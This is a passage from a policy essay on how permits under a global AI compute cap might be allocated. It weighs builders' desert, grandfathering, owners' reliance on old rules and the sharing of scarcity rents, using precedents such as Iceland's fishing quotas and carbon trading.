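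Under the same agreement, however, the government gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the resulting profits. Newer research awards may come with stricter terms. Under rules NIST (2026) published in April, applicants may have to give the government shares, royalties or licences to their inventions. *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (Jamison, 2026) reports on the awards the department planned in July.

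Tax relief for datacenters gives taxpayers a weaker claim to the compute. Virginia's audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by exempted companies would not have come to the state without the exemption. Many of those datacenters would presumably have been built in another state, so the exemption would have moved compute without adding to it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that tax incentives matter less to datacenter investment than how quickly a site can get power. Taxpayers who subsidised a datacenter that would have been built anyway can fairly complain to their legislators, but they can't say they produced the compute.

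### Cheap power and weak institutions

A World Bank trade model of 85 countries gives little support to the charge that the builders were simply lucky in the natural advantages of their location, as Saudi Arabia was lucky to have oil. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, calculates that hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost of compute and has much the same price everywhere. Production costs therefore differ between countries by only 12 to 20%, despite large differences in climate and electricity prices. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer, has 5 megawatts of datacenter capacity and almost no foreign investment in datacenters. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing countries but rank in the middle on cost.

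Finance and trust make a larger difference. Paying ten percentage points more for capital than the big cloud companies do adds about $0.29 to a developing-country operator's costs for each hour a chip runs, about four times the gap in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. In Lokshin's model, developing countries also lose nearly all of their potential exports when customers in rich countries are reluctant to send their computing to states they distrust.

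The narrow range of production costs is the firmer result, because it follows from everyone buying the same chips. The finding about institutions depends on softer data. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) lists several inputs as the author's own estimates, including each country's datacenter capacity. The index of electricity grid reliability is based partly on a ranking of how well each country is governed, so some of the link between good government and cheap, dependable compute is built into the data.

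If institutions do explain most of the difference, the builders can argue that their countries earned their advantage. But a child born in Bishkek didn't choose Kyrgyzstan's courts or credit rating, just as she didn't choose its climate. Weak institutions are bad luck for the people born under them, even if earlier generations were responsible. Kyrgyzstan's government can change its regulations, but it has much less control over the interest rates foreign lenders charge or whether American customers trust it.

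Taiwan shows how much a government can do. It had no obvious natural advantage in chips when it opened Hsinchu Science Park, modeled on Silicon Valley, in 1980. The National Academies cite an estimate that firms inside the park are 66% more productive than firms outside, though some of the gap may exist because better firms moved in. Taiwan also had help that few countries could arrange, including engineers with American doctorates and a former head of Texas Instruments among its advisers.

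Free permits would do little to make up for weak institutions. At the illustrative price of $1,000 a year, a permit costs about $0.11 for each hour a chip runs, less than half of the $0.29 that expensive capital adds. A Kyrgyz operator who got permits free could still have higher costs than an American company that had to buy them, and might earn more by selling them. Cheaper loans and a treaty that made foreign customers confident about sending work to Kyrgyzstan would each do more to bring datacenters there.

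### Inherited knowledge

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon defended a basic income in *UBI and the Flat Tax* (2000), a response to the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, by arguing that a society's members jointly own many of the physical and intellectual resources that make it productive. Comparing the richest countries with the poorest, he concluded that this "social capital" produces at least about 90% of income in places like the United States. By his reasoning, a flat tax of 90% would return that wealth to its owners. He proposed 70%, which would let people keep 30% of their income, three times the share that, by his "rough guess", they had earned.

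If people in a rich country earn ten times as much as people in a poor one, the gap equals nine-tenths of the rich country's income. Simon credits the whole gap to social capital, but some of it comes from privately funded machinery and from differences in workers' own skills.

*The Place Premium* (2008), by Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, made a more careful comparison by estimating how much more a worker of the same ability would earn in the United States than at home. A worker from Bolivia, the median country in the sample, would earn 2.7 times as much, and one from Nigeria 8.4 times. Simon's method would credit the United States with 63% of the Bolivian's American wage and 88% of the Nigerian's. Both shares still include the effect of private machinery.

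Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly reach a similar conclusion in *Unjust Deserts* (2008) by looking at growth over time. Part of their evidence is Robert Solow's finding that US output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that only an eighth of the increase came from additional capital. Solow attributed the rest to technical change. Alperovitz and Daly argue that people today owe most of their income to knowledge they inherited, so society is entitled to recover much more of that income, mainly from the rich.

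Solow's seven-eighths is a remainder, however, so it includes everything he did not measure separately, such as better schooling. The economist Moses Abramovitz called such remainders a "measure of our ignorance". Solow's figure also includes inventions that people made during those forty years rather than inherited.

When several people independently invent the same thing, it suggests that existing knowledge had put the next step within reach, which is further evidence for *Unjust Deserts*. EUV fits this pattern. In the year that Kinoshita presented his results in Japan, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed a similar technique to the American government, whose reviewers dismissed it. If Kinoshita had chosen another subject, someone else would probably have had the idea. But the first products made with EUV reached customers only in 2019, after 33 years of further work that inherited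 knowledge does not account for.

Percentages also can't settle how much of a chip is due to the builders, because making chips takes both engineers and knowledge of physics. Asking how much each contributed is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Simon's figure may show that Nvidia's engineers would produce little starting from nothing, but so would any other group, and it doesn't follow that someone else is owed nine-tenths of the result.

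The builders can add that the knowledge was available to anyone. VerWey shows that much of the work on EUV appeared in journals, conference papers and patents. Canon gave up on EUV by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, while ASML continued. Nozick would also deny that using freely offered knowledge creates a debt. He imagined neighbours who set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. He argued that someone who enjoyed listening from the window still doesn't owe the others a day's work, because people can't impose a debt by providing a benefit nobody asked for.

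That reply works for published physics, but chip factories also depend on knowledge that was never open to everyone. The Intel-led group received the rights to the inventions it funded, and the American government kept it from licensing them to Japanese lithography companies. The group's former head later blamed that exclusion for the lack of competition in EUV. Much practical skill spreads only when people change jobs. About 13,000 ITRI staff moved into industry between 1973 and 2008, many of them to companies around Hsinchu, too far away for an engineer in Nairobi to learn from them.

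Simon assigns the inheritance to the members of one society. That seems too narrow for AI chips, since the knowledge behind them came from Japan, Europe and the United States, and much of the physics is older than any chip company. Inherited knowledge could therefore give people in Malawi a claim that public subsidies do not give them. But the argument applies just as well to vaccines, bridges and shoes, so it gives no special reason to divide compute equally.

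### Property as a product of law

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that markets depend on contract law, courts and police, which governments need taxes to provide. Without taxes there would be no market incomes like today's, so people can't have a right to their whole pre-tax income. In their view, people own what they have under a just legal system, taxes included. This argument doesn't require an estimate of anyone's contribution.

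On Murphy and Nagel's view, the law decides how far property extends, so Amazon can't object to a compute cap merely because it reduces what Amazon may do with its property. Amazon can still object that the law is unjust. Marriage also depends on law, but a government would still wrong couples if it dissolved their marriages whenever it liked. Murphy and Nagel accept that property rules have to be just, so their argument answers one objection to a cap but doesn't show that any particular division is right.

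The argument also gives little support to the claims of people outside the country whose laws protect the property. American courts and police protect Microsoft's datacenters in Virginia, which suggests that Americans may set the terms of ownership. Nagel himself argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that full duties of economic justice hold only among people under the same sovereign. Anyone extending the argument worldwide has to show that a compute treaty, which would create permits and enforce them across borders, resembles a legal system closely enough.

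### Do the foundations have to be deserved?

Nozick answers arguments from luck by saying that the foundations of desert need not be "themselves deserved, all the way down". People can earn something by using assets they "just may have, not illegitimately". A violinist can deserve applause without having deserved her hearing. If people also had to deserve the foundations they built on, nobody would deserve anything. The taxpayers who funded TSMC would lose their claim too, because their incomes also depended on inherited knowledge and where they were born.

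This is a good reply to the charge that builders were lucky in their country or century. It is less useful against taxpayers who never received the return they were promised, because their objection is to an unpaid debt, not luck. It also applies only to what people hold legitimately, so a company that benefited from unjust export controls would have to defend those controls separately.

Companies that settled any debts to taxpayers and bought their chips lawfully therefore keep their claim to the chips, but not the stronger claim that they deserve everything the chips make possible, because other people supplied much of what was needed to make the chips. Nobody can work out how much the companies do deserve by subtracting a percentage for each kind of help. When ITRI's engineers moved to TSMC, for example, the company gained from public money, its location near Hsinchu and knowledge that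 RCA had passed on, so deducting all three would count the same engineers three times.

The builders' claim to permits was already weaker, and having had so much help makes it harder for them to argue that permits should reward their work. But a government can repay taxpayers in shares, and other countries can help Kyrgyzstan with loans, without giving permits to the taxpayers or to Kyrgyzstan.

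## Should present holdings be protected because owners relied on the old rules?

A company can have a fair complaint about new rules even if it never earned a share of the permits. A family that buys a house on a quiet road has done nothing to deserve the quiet, but a council that reroutes a motorway past the front door still upsets plans the family made in good faith. Owners of AI chips could similarly say that they bought them when anyone could run as many as they liked, and that a treaty shouldn't suddenly make that spending worthless. This argument rests on the owners' reliance on the old rules, so it doesn't matter who invented the chips or subsidised the factories.

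### The grandfathering formula

Regulators usually protect reliance through grandfathering, which gives each holder a quota in proportion to what it held before the rules changed:

quota = reduction factor × baseline holding

Suppose the world had 50 million H100e when a cap of 40 million took effect. The reduction factor would be 0.8, so a firm with a million H100e could run 800,000. Factors can differ between parties. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, notes that the Kyoto Protocol held most rich countries to 92% of their 1990 emissions but allowed Australia 108% and Iceland 110%.

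*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) traces the name "grandfathering" to laws in the American South that exempted men whose grandfathers had voted, and so mainly white men, from literacy tests and poll taxes. Regulators have since used the method for carbon permits in the European Union, groundwater in California and taxis in New York. It is especially common in fishing. UHERO's *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* reports that 91% of the world's major fisheries with tradable or individual quotas based them at least partly on past catch, including 54% that used past catch alone, while only 3% held auctions.

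Politics explains much of this. Huber (2019) observes that environmental regulators always face businesses that are already operating and people with settled expectations. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of legal, economic and political research, finds that the method is sometimes the only way to get existing users to negotiate. That may be a good reason to accept it, but it doesn't show that the method is fair. Knight points out that someone may be right to pay protection money without making the extortion legitimate.

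Knight also distinguishes three versions of grandfathering. The strong version sets quotas by past use alone, which would keep poor countries poor. In the weak version, past use only breaks ties. Knight defends the moderate version, in which past use is one reason among several for a larger quota.

### What makes an expectation legitimate?

People plan their lives around what they expect to be allowed to do, and *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice* (Meyer and Sanklecha 2014) argues that frustrating those expectations can cause significant harm. But not every disappointed person has a claim. For example, someone who wakes up convinced that Austria is about to pay them €50 million is not wronged when no payment comes (Meyer and Sanklecha 2011, *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*).

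On their account, an expectation is well founded if it describes the present correctly and there is no good reason to expect radical change during the period it covers. They think this is true of rich countries' residents' expectation that they can keep emitting at high levels, even though those levels are unjust. The laws that permit such emissions are old, and governments can respond to climate change without overthrowing their legal systems. If the response required a revolution in how people live and produce things, the expectation would not be well founded.

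Meyer and Sanklecha also ask whether a state may force people to give up an expectation. A legitimate state may do so by passing a legitimate law. Reliance is therefore no reason to abandon a compute cap, though it could affect how states introduce one.

Chip owners can reasonably expect to run the chips they have bought until those chips wear out. But they never had good reason to expect to keep a fixed share of the world's compute, because competitors were free to buy more chips.

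Green (2020), in *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations*, would give owners' plans for their existing chips no weight when a government changes the law. E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* sets out his reasons and answers them. Green thinks nobody can count on a particular law lasting, because legislatures exist to make and change laws. In his view, expectations matter morally when they come from a norm that both sides share, as when two housemates take turns cooking dinner, and a regulator and a coal company share no such norm. He also worries that investigating what thousands of people actually expected would be costly and intrusive.

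The chapter replies that a law can't be expected to last forever, but an investor may reasonably expect it to last a few years. As for the investigations, governments can require claimants to prove their own losses. Green is right that a company can't treat silence in the law as a promise, but a government can also encourage investment. If Virginia shut down datacenters without warning after attracting them with tax relief, the builders could fairly say that the state had encouraged the spending it was now making worthless.

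That complaint is against the government of Virginia or the United States, which limits what it can justify in a treaty. An article in E-International Relations argues that expectations count when someone else is responsible for them, so fossil fuel companies can have claims against states that kept granting licences and subsidies. The states can't make the same claim internationally, because no world regulator led them to expect anything. Malawi never encouraged Microsoft to build in Virginia. If Microsoft relied on American policy, the natural remedy is a payment from the American government rather than a larger American quota that leaves less for Malawi.

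### Legal change as an investment risk

The legal economist Louis Kaplow went further in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). To an investor, he argued, a loss caused by a new law is much like a loss caused by a new competitor. Governments don't generally compensate firms for losses to competitors. Compensating them for losses from new laws has the drawback that investors who know the government will cover their losses stop taking the risk of legal change into account.

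Suppose a datacenter costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of becoming worthless because of a cap. An investor who bears that risk will build only if the project is worth at least $1.11 billion in the other 90% of cases. An investor guaranteed full compensation would also build one worth $1.01 billion, and taxpayers would cover the expected loss. Investors who don't want the risk can spread their money across many industries or buy insurance.

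Kaplow's argument is strongest when the new law is good and the losers can protect themselves. Alphabet shareholders can diversify easily, but a technician whose only skill is maintaining one company's servers can't, and neither can a small town that borrowed to supply a datacenter with water. Investors may also demand higher returns everywhere if they think governments will seize assets whenever it suits them.

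In early 2022, a datacenter investor had little reason to expect a cap. By 2024, that investor would have known about the industry leaders' 2023 warning, the Bletchley Park meeting and an American executive order that told developers to report very large training runs and computing clusters. Governments clearly thought they could regulate compute, though none of these steps limited how much a company could own. An investor in late 2026 could also have read Plan A and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

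The American government, however, signaled the opposite. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's national chip limits, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to speed up permits for datacenters. An investor in 2026 could reasonably have thought a global cap unlikely, but not impossible.

That is enough for Kaplow, because investors can put a price on an unlikely event. It may not defeat an expectation under Meyer and Sanklecha's test, which requires a good reason to believe that radical change is coming. The disagreement matters because, in the worked case, owners bought about five-sixths of the chips after January 2025, when the warning signs were already public. Their strongest reliance claims are to the chips they bought earliest, which will soon be obsolete.

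### Protecting those who would lose most

Some philosophers defend grandfathering by appealing to the harm a cut would do, rather than to what anyone was entitled to expect. *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight 2013) describes two equally rich people, High and Low, who emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their combined emissions to 10. Equal shares would halve High's emissions and leave Low's unchanged. Knight would give High 6 tonnes and Low 4, because High's job, home and habits depend on emitting, and a drop to 5 would hurt her more than losing 1 tonne would hurt Low.

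If a third person, Poor, is added, Poor comes first, because an extra tonne improves Poor's life more than either of the others'. Knight thinks poor countries should receive whatever emissions they need for development before rich countries argue over the rest. Grandfathering then mainly affects the division among rich countries. Australia might have to cut from 18.2 tonnes per person to 8, and Germany from 9 to 4.

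The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that high emitters, like men who lose the privileges of a sexist workplace, have no right to compensation, at least where they should have seen that the old rules were obviously illegitimate. Knight agrees that women should not compensate the men, but he thinks men who lost less could compensate any who had built their whole careers around the old system. The objection is weaker against chip owners than against recent emitters, since buying chips was lawful and few people thought it obviously wrong.

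Knight's argument protects high users for as long as the same quota would hurt them more than it would hurt low users, which might be a long time in a country of distant suburbs with few trains. Dependence on frontier AI is much more recent. A company that rebuilt its customer service around AI agents in 2025 would have trouble going back, but probably less than a city designed around cars would have giving them up.

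Knight's argument also supports protecting the people who depend on the chips rather than the chips' owners, because companies have no welfare of their own. If a hospital in Hamburg depends on a model running in Virginia, turning off the chips would hurt patients in Germany. That is a reason to keep the hospital's service running, which a treaty could do by reserving permits for essential uses, without giving Amazon a quota based on everything it owns.

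The philosopher Rudolf Schuessler offers a more limited defence in a chapter on grandfathering in a book edited by Meyer and Sanklecha. He would protect people only from bad luck that comes as an outside shock. Citizens of industrialised countries suffered such a shock around 1990, when they learned through no fault of their own that their way of life had to change. He thinks relatively affluent people should then get time to adapt, not compensation, so rich countries would make a series of proportional cuts from a reference year such as 1990.

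Under this approach, protection has to end, because it exists only to give people time to adapt. Poor countries would have to wait while rich ones adapted, so the length of the delay matters. A small company that rents chips and has never thought about AI policy could call a cap an external shock. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would find that harder, since their leaders signed the 2023 warning.

### A quota that fades

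Owners could be given the working life of a chip to adapt. In 2025 Amazon began depreciating some of its servers over five years instead of six, Meta moved to five and a half, and Alphabet used six. If protected quotas shrank each year by a fifth of their original size, the American claim in the worked case would fall from 28.8 million H100e to zero in five years. If the released permits were divided by population, holdings would converge to equal shares over the same period.

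The quota would fall much faster than the chips wore out. The table assumes that every chip lasts exactly five years, that the stock grew 3.3-fold a year before the cap, and that American owners bought no replacements. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| Years after the cap begins | Protected quota | Original chips still working | Chips without a protected permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 0 |
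| 1 | 23.0 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 26.2 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Owners would have to buy permits for the chips in the last column or switch them off. A treaty could avoid this by giving each chip a permit that expired five years after its purchase. Owners could then carry out almost all of their plans, but other countries would get hardly any of the American quota for three years, and would get most of it only in the fifth.

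Permits tied to particular chips would also encourage owners to keep old hardware running. American air pollution law had a similar effect when it exempted old power plants from standards for new ones. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) concludes that such exemptions discourage some worthwhile modernisation and can be justified as fair only with significant limits.

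Five years of protection may be more than reliance requires. An H100 that cost $31,000 and rented continuously for $2 an hour would earn back its price in about 21 months, before electricity and other costs. Under a proposal in E-International Relations, companies would recover only what they spent because of a false expectation, not the profits they hoped to make. If a cap shut down that chip after two years, its owner could claim at most about $18,600, the part of the price not yet written off. Three more years of rent would have brought in $52,560.

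A treaty could pay owners cash instead of giving them a shrinking quota. At the illustrative permit price of $1,000 a year, the free permits that American owners would receive over five years of annual reductions would be worth about $86 billion. If permits were tradable, owners would be about as well off with that sum in cash, which they could use to buy the same permits. Other countries would be better off, because they could use or sell the permits from the first day.

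The two methods also burden different people, since a fading quota makes latecomers wait and cash compensation makes taxpayers pay. Under the reliance argument, the government that encouraged the building should provide the money. But cash could become very expensive if the treaty prohibited trade, because equal division would then idle 27.1 million H100e in the United States at once. Paying owners the part of the purchase price they had not yet written off could cost roughly $700 billion, though probably less, since newer chips cost less for the same speed.

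### Iceland's fishing quotas

Iceland's fishing quotas show what can happen when protection has no end date. The country began limiting catches in the 1980s and based each boat's quota on its catch between 1980 and 1983. A 1990 law made the system permanent and let holders sell or lease their quotas, although it declared the fish the common property of the nation.

Two fishermen, Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson, later bought a boat that came without a quota. The authorities refused to give them one, so they had to rent from existing holders at prices they considered exorbitant. In 2001 they announced that they would fish without a quota, and they were fined when they did. After losing in Iceland's Supreme Court, they complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

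In *Haraldsson and Sveinsson v. Iceland* (2007), a majority of the committee found, with several members dissenting, that Iceland had violated the covenant's guarantee of equality before the law. The committee accepted that any quota system favours some people, and that past catch may have been a reasonable basis for a temporary measure. It objected that Iceland had turned a temporary right to use public property into permanent private property. When the original holders stopped fishing, they could sell their quotas instead of returning them to the state for fair redistribution.

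The committee asked Iceland to compensate the fishermen and review its system. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up Jurisprudence* (2008) reports that Iceland refused compensation because it feared many similar claims. Iceland also said it might not be able to take the quotas back without paying the holders, even though Icelandic law states that a quota does not give anyone ownership. The fishermen answered that the constitution required no such payment. In 2009, after its banks collapsed, Iceland asked for more time.

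The Government of Iceland (2012) later reported that the committee had closed the case, noting "partly satisfactory implementation". By then the government had proposed laws to let more people into the industry, but the Icelandic Human Rights Centre said the main bill was so complex that it was hard to tell whether it met the committee's recommendations.

The decision supports a quota that fades over time rather than a permanent one, though it is not binding and concerns people within a single country. An American start-up without permits would be in a position closer to that of the two fishermen than Kenya would, but it couldn't bring the same complaint because the United States has not accepted the procedure for individual cases.

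Iceland's difficulty in reversing its quota policy is also a warning for compute negotiators. Once quotas can be sold, people who bought them at full price have their own reliance claims, often stronger than those of people who got them free. Iceland had this problem even though its law says that quotas aren't property. Permits with an expiry date would be safer, since buyers would know when their rights ended and pay accordingly.

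### Claims under investment treaties

Some owners might seek compensation through investment treaties, which usually let foreign investors take a government to arbitration for seizing their property or denying them "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals have often read that phrase as protecting investors' legitimate expectations. In *Antin v. Spain* (2018), a tribunal awarded two investors more than €100 million after Spain cut support it had promised to solar power plants.

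Ordinary safety rules are harder to challenge. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company lost its case over California's ban on a petrol additive. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose is not normally expropriation unless the government specifically promised the investor not to make such a rule. A datacenter owner with a written promise of that kind would have a much better case than one who only assumed the law would stay the same.

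A company can't use these treaties against its own government, so Microsoft couldn't bring a claim over its datacenters in Virginia. It might bring one over its datacenters near Warsaw under the American treaty with Poland. States that joined a compute cap could agree to exclude such claims among themselves, but their investment treaties with states outside the cap would remain in force.

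## Who should receive the scarcity rents that a cap creates?

A cap would cause losses for which owners might be compensated, but it would also create new income, because users would pay more for compute once nobody could add to the supply. Economists call income a scarcity rent when it exists only because supply is limited and exceeds what suppliers need to keep supplying. The rent could reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a treaty could send it to people who own no chips.

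### How a cap creates rent

Suppose it costs $2 to run one H100e for an hour. That covers electricity, staff, the building, the chip, and the return that lenders and shareholders need to invest. The chip accounts for about $0.71 if an H100 that cost $31,000 runs continuously for five years. As long as anyone may add chips, competition keeps the rental price near $2. If demand pushes the price to $3, owners add chips until it falls back.

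A cap prevents that construction. Users bid up the price until they want only 40 million H100e. If that price is $3, each H100e-hour sells for $1 more than it costs. A chip without a permit earns nothing, so its owner would pay up to $1 an hour for a permit, and the rent goes to whoever holds the permits. The other $2 is the ordinary return on a datacenter, which builders need under any treaty meant to have worn-out chips replaced.

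Compute was already scarce in late 2026, even without a cap. The Korean journalist 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to old ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour by late November for a B200, which is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, or about $4 per H100e.

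Profits from a shortage shrink as factories expand, and cloud companies share them with their suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how the rush for compute raised prices along the whole supply chain, including memory chip prices, and Nvidia's gross margin is above 70%. Under a cap, chipmakers would lose much of this profit. If chips last five years, a stock of 40 million H100e needs 8 million replacements a year, whereas owners added about 30 million in 2026. With factories running far below capacity, chip prices would probably fall, and money that now goes to Nvidia would go to permit holders.

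A cap below the existing stock would make rent harder to separate from ordinary return, because the permit price would include both. Suppose there are 50 million H100e and permits for 40 million. Owners of the surplus chips would rather run them than leave them idle as long as they earned more than the cost of electricity and staff, say $0.50 an hour, so they would bid up to $2.50 an hour for a permit. That price includes the $1 of rent and the $1.50 meant to pay for the chip and the building. It would last until the surplus chips wore out, since nobody buys a new chip without expecting to recover its cost.

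### How much money is at stake

At $1 an hour, a permit for one H100e is worth $8,760 a year, nearly nine times the $1,000 used as an illustration so far. The worked case then yields:

40 million H100e × 8,760 hours × $1 = about $350 billion a year

The table compares free permits in proportion to present holdings with an equal dividend for every person.

| | Free permits by present holdings | Equal dividend |
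|---|---|---|
| United States | $252 billion | $15 billion |
| China | $35 billion | $60 billion |
| Everyone else | $63 billion | $275 billion |

The equal dividend comes to about $43 a person. If the United States kept its $252 billion and shared it among its own residents, each would get about $730.

These sums depend on the cap and on demand. The next table assumes that users spend the same total on compute whatever its price, so a 25% larger cap cuts the price by a fifth. The cost stays at $2.

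| | Rental price | Permit price | Rent per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 40 million H100e | $3.00 | $1.00 | $350 billion | $43 |
| Cap of 30 million | $4.00 | $2.00 | $526 billion | $64 |
| Cap of 50 million | $2.40 | $0.40 | $175 billion | $21 |
| Cap of 60 million | $2.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cap of 40 million, demand down a fifth | $2.40 | $0.40 | $140 billion | $17 |
| Cap of 40 million, demand doubled | $6.00 | $4.00 | $1.4 trillion | $171 |

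A one-third fall in demand would eliminate the rent, so a government that promised its citizens a fixed dividend would be taking a risk.

### What happened when regulators gave permits away

In 2005 the European Union began to cap carbon emissions from power stations and gave the companies nearly all their permits free, but electricity prices still rose. When a company burns coal, it uses up a permit it could have sold for, say, €20, so it treats the €20 as a cost and charges customers for it, even though it got the permit free. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen (2006) estimated that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60% and 100% of the permit price. Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant (2014), who studied the bids of Spanish power plants, found that more than 80% of the permit price was passed on to electricity prices.

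Power companies kept the difference as profit. In 2008 the analysts Point Carbon, in a report for the environmental group WWF, forecast that power companies in five countries would gain between €23 billion and €71 billion over five years. Permit prices then fell sharply, so the actual gains were probably smaller. Since 2013 most European power companies have had to buy their permits at auction.

Amazon would have the same reason to charge $3 an hour if it got its permits free, because it could sell each permit for $1 instead of using it. Free permits would enrich owners without making compute cheaper for a hospital or a start-up.

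In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable permits to make AI more efficient. They explain that the emissions trading schemes in Europe, China, California and South Korea give permits away to stop companies from moving to places with laxer rules. That reason is much weaker under a global cap, since a datacenter that moved from Virginia to Malaysia would still need a permit. It would matter only if some countries stayed outside the treaty.

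Firms may also need far fewer free permits than they ask for. Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder (2001) modelled the American economy under a charge of $25 per ton of carbon and found that coal, oil and gas producers would need no more than about 15% of the permits free to keep their profits. Goulder, Marc Hafstead and Michael Dworsky (2010) simulated a national cap-and-trade scheme and found a similar share for the industries it would hurt most. The share is small because customers bear most of the cost through higher prices. Both results come from models, though the European experience supports the idea that firms pass the cost on to customers.

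The finding carries over to compute only if the cap is close to the existing stock of chips. When there are exactly as many permits as chips, owners who pay $1 an hour for each permit still earn their ordinary $2 and need no free permits. If there were 50 million H100e but permits for only 40 million, permits would auction for $2.50 an hour and raise $876 billion a year, while owners would lose the $657 billion a year that had been paying for their chips and buildings. They would need 75% of the permits free to break even.

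A treaty could reduce that loss by letting every owner run 80% of their chips for a fixed fee of $1 an hour. Owners would then lose returns only on their idle chips, and compensating them would cost about $131 billion a year, or three-eighths of the rent. That is still well above Goulder's 15%, but the payments would end when the surplus chips wore out, which would take between three and four years if the stock is as young as recent growth implies.

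### Who has a claim to the rent?

Builders have a weaker claim to the rent than to the chips, because they would supply the same compute without the rent. But they can fairly insist on a generous definition of ordinary return. Investors who fund ten risky datacenters and lose money on six need a high profit on the other four, and a treaty that treated that profit as rent would take part of the return they needed to fund any of the ten.

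Host states supply power and water, and people near a datacenter may face noise and higher electricity bills. Those burdens justify a payment that covers them, but not the entire rent, which would be just as large if the same chips were somewhere else. Giving the rent to host states would also send most of it to the United States.

People who use AI pay the rent. If a hospital in Hamburg pays $3 an hour for computing in Virginia, the extra dollar comes from Germany. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose "token taxes", surcharges on the use of AI models at the point of sale, partly because these capture value where people use AI rather than where companies host it. Such a tax would keep the rent in Germany, but it would do little for Malawi, where few people buy AI services.

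The body that enforces the treaty needs money too. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. Even $10 billion a year would be under 3% of the rent. A fixed budget would be safer than a percentage of the rent, because in the example above a percentage would raise the body's income by half if it cut the cap to 30 million.

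The classic argument that rents belong equally to everyone is in Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879). George, an American journalist, observed that a vacant lot in a growing city becomes more valuable while its owner does nothing, because other people build streets, shops and houses around it. He proposed taxing away the value of the land and leaving buildings and crops untaxed. Owners could stay where they were: "It is not necessary to confiscate land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent." *Narrative*, a short statement of his followers' case, extends the idea to the radio spectrum and the atmosphere. It favors an equal cash dividend over welfare payments because a dividend needs no means test and carries no stigma.

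Permits suit George's argument better than land does. If a landowner drained a field decades ago, it is hard to separate the value of the soil from the value of the work. Nobody improves a permit, so its market price shows the rent directly. But George argued that a community creates the value of its own land. Under a compute cap, the value comes from restraint by every state that could have built more, so the community that creates it is at least as large as the treaty's membership.

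### Sky Trust, and Cap and Share

Peter Barnes, an American entrepreneur, turned this reasoning into a plan for carbon in *Who Owns the Sky?* (2001). A "Sky Trust" would sell a limited number of permits to the companies that bring fossil fuels into the economy and divide the proceeds equally among everyone living in the United States. At first, some of the money would go to a fund for the workers and communities hit hardest. Barnes modeled the trust on Alaska, which invests part of its oil income and has paid every resident an equal dividend since 1982 ($1,000 in 2025).

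The Sky Trust would have paid only Americans, but Cap and Share, which the Irish think tank Feasta proposed in 2005, can work worldwide. The economist Adrien Fabre's version would sell permits to fossil fuel companies and pay everyone over 15 about €44 a month in its first years, enough by his estimate to lift 700 million people out of extreme poverty. About 71% of the world's people would gain. In surveys that Fabre and two colleagues published in 2025, 76% of Europeans and 54% of Americans supported such a scheme even after learning what it would cost them.

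A compute dividend of $43 a year would be less than a tenth of that, but it would still be worth at least two weeks' income to someone living on $3 a day. It would be hard to deliver, since more than a billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues that most plans for sharing the wealth from AI stop at national borders, and calls for a global system of dividends. Until one exists, the money would have to go through governments, and some of them would keep it.

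### When governments took the rent

The United States has taxed the rent from a cap on a manufactured good before. To carry out the Montreal Protocol, it gave existing companies the right to make and import ozone-depleting chemicals in proportion to their past sales. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that higher prices would bring these companies between $1.8 billion and $7.2 billion by 2000. Congress responded in 1989 with a tax that started at $1.37 a pound, multiplied by each chemical's power to destroy ozone. The base rate rose to $5.35 by 1995, and the tax raised about $2.9 billion in its first five years. The Treasury collected much of the income the quotas had created, and the companies kept their quotas and factories.

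American export controls make advanced AI chips scarce in China, so permission to sell them there is valuable. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December, President Trump set the share at 25% for Nvidia's faster H200. In January 2026 the government made this share a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

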